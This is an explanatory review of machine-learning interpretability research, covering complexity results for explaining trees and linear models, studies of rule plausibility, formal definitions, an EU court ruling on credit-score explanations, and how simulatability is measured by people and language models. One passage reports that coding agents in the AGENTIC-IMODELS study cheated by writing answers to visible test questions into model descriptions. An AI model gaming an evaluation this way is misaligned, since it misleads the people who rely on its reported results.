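In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues compare models with yes-or-no inputs by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about their predictions. They count a question as easy if the time needed to answer it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Computer scientists believe that any method for answering the hard questions becomes impractically slow on some large models.

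Several of the questions are about a sufficient reason, which is a set of facts about a case that settles the model's answer whatever the other facts are. These are the results:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the answer? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these facts settle the answer? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
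| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| If only some facts are known, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Trees beat neural networks on every question, which fits the common view that trees are more interpretable. Linear classifiers also beat neural networks on every question except the last. Neither trees nor linear classifiers are better overall, because linear classifiers do better on finding the smallest sufficient reason and trees do better on counting.

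The sleep apnoea score shows why the smallest reason is easy to find in a linear model. It gives 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for high blood pressure and up to 4 for weight, subtracts 6 for women, and predicts apnoea if the total is above 1. A man of 65 with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 25 scores 8. To find the shortest reason for his result:

1. Rank the facts by how far the total would fall if each were different. Being a man comes first, with 6 points. His age and his blood pressure are worth 4 each.
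2. Keep only the first fact and assume the worst about the others. A man with no points for anything else scores 0, so being a man is not enough.
3. Add the next fact and try again. A man of 60 or over scores at least 4, so he always gets a positive result.

The shortest reason is therefore that he is a man of 60 or over, and neither his blood pressure nor his weight could have changed the answer. The method works because the number of points each fact adds doesn't depend on the other facts, so it is always best to keep the facts that count most.

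A tree has no single ranking of facts, because a fact can be decisive on one branch and irrelevant on another. Even if someone knows that the shortest reason for a tree's answer uses five of twenty facts, there may be no method much better than trying the 15,504 possible sets of five.

Explaining why a case got its answer is harder with a rule list than with a tree. With a tree, a computer can quickly find a reason that contains no unnecessary facts, although a shorter one may exist. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved that even this is hard for rule lists. A logistic regression that gives a yes or no therefore has an advantage over both trees and rule lists in explaining its answers.

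Trees' advantage in counting mostly disappears for models that people can calculate by hand. Counting is hard for linear classifiers when the weights can be any numbers, because a great many combinations may fall just above or just below the threshold. Barceló and colleagues show that it becomes easy when the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in points tables. A computer can then work through the items and tally how many combinations give each total.

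All these results describe what happens as models grow, so they reveal little about small ones. Blum and Vempala said of mental arithmetic that when the inputs are short, the number of steps matters more than how fast that number grows. Any prediction from a tree with three tests on each path can be explained with at most three facts. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva found that general-purpose logic programs explained practical rule lists quickly, even though the problem has been proved hard in general. The results also measure a computer's work rather than a person's, which is why Barceló and colleagues do not present their measure as the right definition of interpretability.

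### Reasons that are nearly certain

Strict sufficient reasons are often too long to use. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an extreme example. A linear classifier has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs, one with a weight of 1,000 and the others with a weight of 1 each, and it outputs yes if the weights of the true inputs total at least 1,250. When every input is true, the shortest strict reason has 251 facts, the heavy input and any 250 of the others. But if the heavy input is true and the others are set by coin tosses, the classifier outputs yes more than 99.9999% of the time. Most people would accept that one input as the explanation.

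Koriche and colleagues describe a more ordinary case, in which a bank approves a loan. A reason that holds without exception might need six facts about the applicant, including income, citizenship and length of employment. If the applicant can accept a reason that fails for 2% of similar people, income and level of debt might be enough.

Linear models have the advantage over decision trees here too. Subercaseaux and colleagues found a fast way to identify short reasons that make a linear model's output nearly certain, if the required level of certainty can vary slightly. No fast method exists for decision trees unless some widely held beliefs about computation are wrong.

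Linear models do worse on other questions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) asks whether knowing certain inputs, such as age and sex, is enough to determine a model's answer for every possible person instead of just one. Checking this is hard even for a linear classifier. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) looks at models that combine the answers of several smaller ones. A combination of decision trees becomes easier to explain when it has fewer trees, but a combination of just two linear models is already hard to explain. Which models are easiest to explain therefore depends on what people want to know.

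### Longer rules can be more convincing

A designer who wants a rule that people can apply by hand will make it as short as possible. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people also find short rules more believable. They showed people pairs of about equally accurate rules, one short and one long, and asked which was more plausible. The rules covered poisonous mushrooms, quality of life in cities, traffic accidents and film ratings. In a list from a program biased toward short rules, the first rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has a foul smell. The first rule from a program biased toward longer rules has five conditions, which concern the mushroom's veil, gills, bruising, ring and stalk.

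In the first experiment, 258 people made 1,002 judgements, and they did not clearly prefer shorter rules on any of the four subjects. The correlation between length and plausibility, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no link, was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, so people tended to prefer longer rules there. It was close to zero for traffic and films.

One explanation is that people are making a mistake. In a study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read a description of Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate. Most then judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Adding "feminist" makes the bank teller sound more like Linda, and extra conditions may make a rule more convincing in the same way.

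Some people may also misread "and". A party for "friends and colleagues" can include guests who are only one or the other. In a second experiment, the researchers added questions to the entry quiz that people could answer correctly only if they took "and" to mean that every condition must hold. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms.

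When the quiz included the questions about "and", 31% of people failed it for cities and 44% for mushrooms, compared with 11% and 13% without those questions. Some may have failed for other reasons, but a person who misreads "and" will apply the rule to the wrong cases, which is worrying if people are expected to apply rules by hand.

A preference for longer rules isn't always a mistake, though. "It has a trunk" is enough to pick out an elephant, but a description that adds the grey skin, the tusks and the big ears gives a much better idea of what an elephant is. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short, and preferred a model that showed how every fact counted for or against the diagnosis.

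A designer can partly satisfy both needs by keeping the rule short and printing beside it other typical facts that people don't need for the calculation. Another team of researchers tried this, and medical experts found the rules more plausible with the extra facts.

### Formal definitions from 2025 and 2026

Recent definitions of interpretability give calculation very different roles. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) offers the one closest to simulatability. Under this definition, a model is interpretable to a person if the two always reach the same result from the same inputs, once someone has translated the inputs and outputs into terms the person uses. The person doesn't have to follow the model's steps. For example, someone who knows which numbers are even can match a model that detects even numbers, however the model does it.

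By this definition, a person who can carry out a model's calculation understands the model, because they always get its answer. A doctor who applied the asthma rule exactly as written would count as understanding it. That seems right if understanding means knowing what the model does, but not if it means knowing why the pattern is there.

The definition is also hard to check directly. For pictures made of 100 black or white dots, checking it would mean comparing the person's answers with the model's on 2^100 pictures, or about 1.3 × 10^30. The researchers propose describing each picture with a few familiar concepts, such as "red" or "round", and comparing answers on those instead.

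Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, add a limit on effort. For a user with limited time and memory, they require a model to use concepts in the same sense as the user does, to compute its output from those concepts alone, and to combine them only in ways the user can handle. A rule with a thousand conditions fails the last requirement, even if every condition is clear.

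*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines interpretability more permissively, as a user's ability to "compute, approximate, or describe the model", so calculation is only one of three ways to qualify. Someone who knows roughly how each weight affects the risk would have some understanding of a logistic regression, even if they could not calculate the exact probability.

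*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) measures the length of the model's description and adds the difficulty of interpreting its parts. That difficulty depends on the person. The bank's rule about "column 17" has a short description but would be hard to interpret, at least for customers who don't know what column 17 contains.

### What the EU's highest court accepts as an explanation

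In Europe, the difference between a calculation and an explanation now has legal consequences. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, told her little except that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her, however, suggested that her credit was very good.

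EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. A court in Vienna asked an expert what this required. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. This is close to what someone would need to recalculate the score. The expert also wanted the company to provide scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the information was accurate.

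The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let them see which of their data the company used and how. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.

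The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much their data would have had to change to produce a different result. This is close to asking for the smallest change that reverses a model's answer, which is easy to find for both trees and linear classifiers.

The judges objected to complex formulas and exhaustive descriptions, and a five-line table is neither. They did not say that a short rule list or points table would be inadequate. A reader can also see directly from a points table how a different answer would have changed the total. Someone might still have to explain what the items mean and which applied to the customer.

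A company also can't withhold the information simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

A lender could probably meet the court's standard with a logistic regression that no customer could calculate. In the earlier example, the lender could tell the rejected applicant that it had used her missed payments and her years in the same job, and that it would have accepted her if she had missed one fewer payment.

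## How is simulatability measured when nobody could do the calculation?

Nobody can work through a large neural network on paper, but people can still try to predict its output. Researchers test simulatability by asking people, or increasingly language models, to make these predictions, usually after giving them an explanation of how the network behaves. The score depends on how often the predictions match the network's outputs.

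### From doing the steps to predicting the result

Lipton's definition required a person to step through every calculation. A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed two experiments that don't require this:

- In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation, and has to give the model's output, whether or not that output is true.
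- In counterfactual simulation, a person receives an input, the model's output and an explanation, and has to say what would need to change for the model to give some other output.

For the lender's model, forward simulation means predicting whether it will accept an applicant. Counterfactual simulation means working out what would have changed the decision, for example that a refused applicant would have been accepted with one fewer missed payment.

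Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted experiments that would work equally well whether the explanation was the model itself or a separate account of a model too complicated to show. Forward simulation is hand calculation when the explanation is a four-line rule list, but it can only be an informed guess when the explanation is a few highlighted words from a film review that a neural network has classified. The word simulatability now covers both. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when "a person can predict its behavior on new inputs", and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines the term in much the same way.

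Hase and Bansal also changed counterfactual simulation by giving people an edited input and asking them to predict the model's output for it. This is easier to organise than having people invent their own edits, and it has become the usual version.

The usual measure for both kinds of simulation is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

The subtraction matters because people can often predict a model's output without knowing anything about the model. Hase and Bansal's film-review classifier classified 81% of reviews correctly, so someone who could always tell a positive review from a negative one would match its output 81% of the time without any explanation.

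### Explanations that give the answer away

An explanation can also contain the output that people are supposed to predict. The popular method LIME fits a small linear model that imitates the complicated one near a single case. Its explanation lists the weights and the predicted output, so a person who sees it only has to copy the answer. Hase and Bansal note that three earlier studies used the same cases for explanation and testing.

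They avoided this in their forward test by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another. They also chose test cases so that the model was wrong on half of them, and someone who always guessed the true answer would score only 50%.

The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, so there were 39 tests, which produced 2,166 usable answers. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

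In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases again, with explanations, and predicted the new cases again. They couldn't look at the studied cases while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version, first without an explanation of the original and then with one.

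Two of the five kinds of explanation were themselves small, readable models. LIME gave a weighted sum, and a method called Anchor gave a short rule. The other three were a similar known case (a prototype), a series of edits that would reverse the output, and a combination of all four. The table gives the students' accuracy without explanations and the change, in percentage points, when they had them:

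| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanation | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Series of edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both subjects. Only two of the twenty changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records and prototypes in the counterfactual test. With twenty comparisons, chance would produce about one such result, so the evidence that any of these explanations helped is modest. LIME's weights did better than Anchor's rules on the income records, but the margins of error, about 9 points either way, were too wide to show that weights work better than rules.

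One of the film reviews shows how a rule can fail. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor explained the rating by the presence of the word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed some other words. Anchor's rule no longer applied, so it couldn't help anyone predict the new output, which was negative. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were right.

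The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reason for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the output correctly.

### Later studies with people

Some of Hase and Bansal's students had trouble remembering what they had learned when they had to use it. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, dealt with this by giving one test case after every two practice cases. They also let participants reword each text and watch the model's output change as they typed. The study's 173 participants worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance.

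Explanations still didn't help people predict the outputs. One model was a logistic regression that gave each word a weight. People who had seen the weights during practice predicted its output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who hadn't. For BERT, a neural network, accuracy was 57.1% without explanations and ranged from 55.7% to 60.5% with them, depending on the explanation. Guessing would be right half the time, so people had barely learned to simulate either model. But people never had the weights in front of them when they made a prediction, so the logistic regression result is not a fair test of hand calculation.

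Participants also tried to edit each review to make the model less confident in its classification, without changing what the review reported about the stay. For one explanation of BERT, the researchers trained a linear model to imitate it, then showed some participants the 20 words that counted most towards each answer and highlighted influential words in the review. In the test cases, these participants reversed BERT's classification 31.6% of the time, compared with 12.4% for those who had practised without explanations.

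Participants could therefore learn to influence a model whose output they could not predict. A person needs to know only a few words that count towards "genuine" to push a classification in that direction, but predicting the classification requires judging how all the words in the review add up.

More recent studies test whether language models can explain their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. For example, a person might see a model's answer to whether a cheetah could outrun a car, then predict its answer to the same question about a sports car. People were told to predict the model's answer even if they thought it was wrong. They predicted more accurately when they could also read the model's explanation of its first answer.

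People can disagree about what an explanation implies. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a model's explanation implied that comparing two animals' lifespans shows which one lives longer. Some people thought this was enough to predict the model's answer about turtles and sharks, but others disagreed because the explanation didn't give either lifespan. The researchers decided to count only questions whose answers follow logically from the explanation, and to measure how often the model's actual answers matched.

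### Replacing people with machines

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) trained a separate program for each kind of explanation. Each program received the same information a human participant would get and learned from examples to predict the model's output.

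The explanations that helped the programs most also helped people most, but the programs were far more accurate. On Hase and Bansal's forward test, people who had LIME explanations were right 81.9% of the time, while a program trained on 1,000 examples made no mistakes. Another task was to predict whether a model's output would rise if one input increased. With LIME, the program was right 99.7% of the time and people 69.4%. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the method for choosing which explanations to test on people, but warn against using a program's accuracy to predict human accuracy.

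A language model needs no such training, because researchers can give it the explanation and ask it to predict what the model being explained will do. Hong and Roth used two language models as judges alongside their human participants. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted fairly well without them.

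The score therefore depends on the judge as well as the explanation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained language models to explain their own unusual behaviour and tested the explanations with five other language models as judges. The explanations helped the weak judges but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations often contained specific, confident claims that were wrong. Before this training, the models' explanations had helped none of the judges.

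### Models designed for a language model to read

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (May 2026), Singh, Tan and colleagues use a language model's answers to design new predictive models. They argue that AI agents will do much of the data analysis that people do now, and that the agents will need models they can read. In their system, a coding agent such as Claude Code writes a new kind of model, tests it, and revises it dozens of times. The agent tries to improve both how well the model predicts and how well a language model can answer questions about it.

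For each question, the language model, usually GPT-4o, receives only a printed description of the predictive model. A linear regression might appear as

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01.

A typical question is what this model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. The answer is 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97, and the language model passes if its answer is close enough.

Of the 200 questions, 43 require calculating the output for a particular case, with up to 20 inputs. Another 37 require calculations on data with more complicated patterns, such as curves and thresholds. The rest cover which inputs matter, how a change in an input affects the output, what input would produce a given output, and the general structure of the model. One question is whether someone could compute the model in ten operations or fewer. This is close to the original idea of simulatability, although the language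 model only has to give an opinion.

While they worked, the coding agents could see 43 of the 200 questions, including some of every type. Singh and colleagues kept the other 157 hidden for a final test. Some agents cheated by writing the answers to the visible questions into the printed description, and their models did much worse on the hidden ones.

Other models predicted well and were also easier for GPT-4o to answer questions about. Singh and colleagues ranked 467 new models and 16 existing ones by their errors on 65 data sets, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The existing model that predicted best, a neural network called TabPFN, had an average rank of 0.16, but GPT-4o could answer only 17% of the hidden questions about it. One of the new models, HingeEBM, ranked 0.19, and GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions about it. GPT-4o answered 69% for ordinary linear regression, the easiest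 existing model to read, but linear regression predicted much less well.

The printed description of HingeEBM replaces some of the model's bent lines with straight ones, but the program still uses the bent lines to make predictions. Someone could do every calculation in the description correctly and still get an answer that differs from the model's prediction. For eight of the ten new models that the researchers examined closely, the agent had designed the description separately from the underlying model. Such a description may be good enough for a language model that needs a rough answer, but a lawyer checking a risk score needs the formula that produced the score.

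### Is easy for a language model easy for a person?

Singh and colleagues say that they don't know how well their scores reflect what people find easy, and they haven't tested the new models on people. Some of their results suggest that the scores can differ from human difficulty. GPT-4o passed 90% of the hidden questions about calculating an output with seven to nine active inputs, but only 29% of those with two to four, even though a person would find a sum of eight terms harder than a sum of three. This is only tentative evidence, because there were just three questions of each type and the precision required may have varied.

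The choice of language model also affects the scores. GPT-5.4 was stricter than GPT-4o, partly because it often declined to answer when the description didn't contain the information. GPT-4o sometimes guessed and was occasionally right. The two language models still produced similar rankings of the predictive models, with a correlation of 0.83, but this doesn't show that either would match results from people.

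In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model simulated the participants in an experiment that required binary decisions about texts. The model was right 76.4% of the time, while the real participants were right 51.3%, little better than chance.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, published in November, argue that a language model can be useful even if its scores are far from human ones, as long as it puts explanations in the same order. They compare it to a pair of badly adjusted thermometers that can still show which of two rooms is warmer. If a language model's error is the difference between its score and the human score, it will get the order of two explanations right whenever

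|error on A − error on B| < |human score on A − human score on B|.

A language model used in place of people could wrongly rank logistic regressions as easier than trees. People calculated 77% of trees and 64% of regressions correctly, a gap of 13 points. A language model that is good at arithmetic could easily score 98% on the trees and 99% on the regressions. It would then overestimate people's accuracy by 21 points on trees and 35 points on regressions. Those errors differ by 14 points, which is enough to reverse the 13-point gap.

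Kenny and colleagues tested 14 language models on versions of five earlier studies with people, which measured, for example, whether explanations help people learn or improve a model. They found that the models' rankings tended to agree with people's, but less reliably where the human results were close. In one study, the results from all but two of the models leaned towards the human order, but only five models' results did so clearly enough to rule out chance. None of the five studies was about calculating a model by hand. Kenny and colleagues expect language models to supplement tests on people rather than replace them.

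### When the simulator doesn't need the explanation

A language model may also predict an output correctly by doing the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (September 2026) showed how much this can distort the scores. They had a language model predict how classifiers would sort new short texts, for example by the writer's emotion or the occupation of the person described. Depending on the test, the language model first received explanations, examples of the classifier's outputs, both or neither.

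With neither, the language model knew only what the task was and what the possible answers were called. It still matched the classifier more than 70% of the time on several data sets. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier was wrong about half of the test cases, so a language model that always gave the true answer would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, it also had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

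0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%.

The language model had no information about the classifier, so it presumably made the same mistakes because the same texts were confusing for both.

Explanations added little to these scores. Three of the four language models improved slightly with them, and the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, did not. Poor explanations scored as well as good ones. In a test with the classes dentist, physician and surgeon, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", which pointed away from dentists. Both methods averaged 0.712. Telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

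One remedy is to hide the names of the answers, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0" and the language model has to rely on the explanations and examples, but this brings back the problem of explanations that give the answer away. Poché and colleagues tested the remedy with an invented explanation that only names the hidden class. It told the language model that Class_0 meant "surgeon", for instance, but nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons. This explanation scored higher than all the real ones.

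These results don't prove that language models ignore explanations. The gains were clearest on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, and the researchers used fairly small language models that didn't reason step by step. But a high score without a comparison is poor evidence that an explanation works. Poché and colleagues recommend using unfamiliar tasks, several language models and more examples that the classifier gets wrong, and always testing an explanation that only leaks the answer.

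Agentic-imodels is less open to the first problem, because its questions use invented data with inputs called x₀ and x₁, about which a language model has no prior knowledge. Kenny and colleagues took a similar precaution in a task based on a well-known blood alcohol formula. They renamed the inputs and made up new relationships between them, since the language models had probably seen the formula. In Agentic-imodels, the agents that wrote answers into their descriptions exploited the second problem.

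Researchers still use scores of this kind. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis posted in November, evaluates highlighted words by how much they improve a program's predictions of a model's output. The thesis predates the September finding. Its simulator is a program trained for the purpose rather than a general language model, so Poché and colleagues' results may not apply to it.

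### What a correct prediction leaves out

Forward simulation keeps one useful part of the original criterion, which is that people have to give an answer someone else can check instead of just reporting that a model seems clear. Researchers can also use forward simulation to compare very different models and explanations, including ones that nobody could calculate by hand.

But this test sets a much lower standard of accuracy than calculation by hand. In Hase and Bansal's best result, LIME explanations on income records raised people's accuracy in predicting the model's output from about 71% to 82%. That counts as a success for an explanation, but people still got nearly one prediction in five wrong. Someone who can calculate a model by hand gets its output right every time, apart from arithmetic mistakes.

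Correctly predicting a model's output doesn't show that a person can check its steps. A lawyer who had read hundreds of COMPAS reports might learn to guess a prisoner's score accurately without knowing how much each questionnaire answer contributed. If the lawyer expected a 3 and the report said 8, either the guess or the score could be wrong, and the lawyer couldn't tell which. With a published points table, the lawyer could add up the points and find out. In a simulation test, researchers would mark the 3 as a mistake because the model's output is the right answer by definition.

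When a language model makes the predictions, the result doesn't even show that a person could make them. The 2019 experiment with trees and logistic regressions was also a forward simulation test, but it came much closer to the original criterion. Its participants could see the whole model and had to calculate the answer unless they guessed it.
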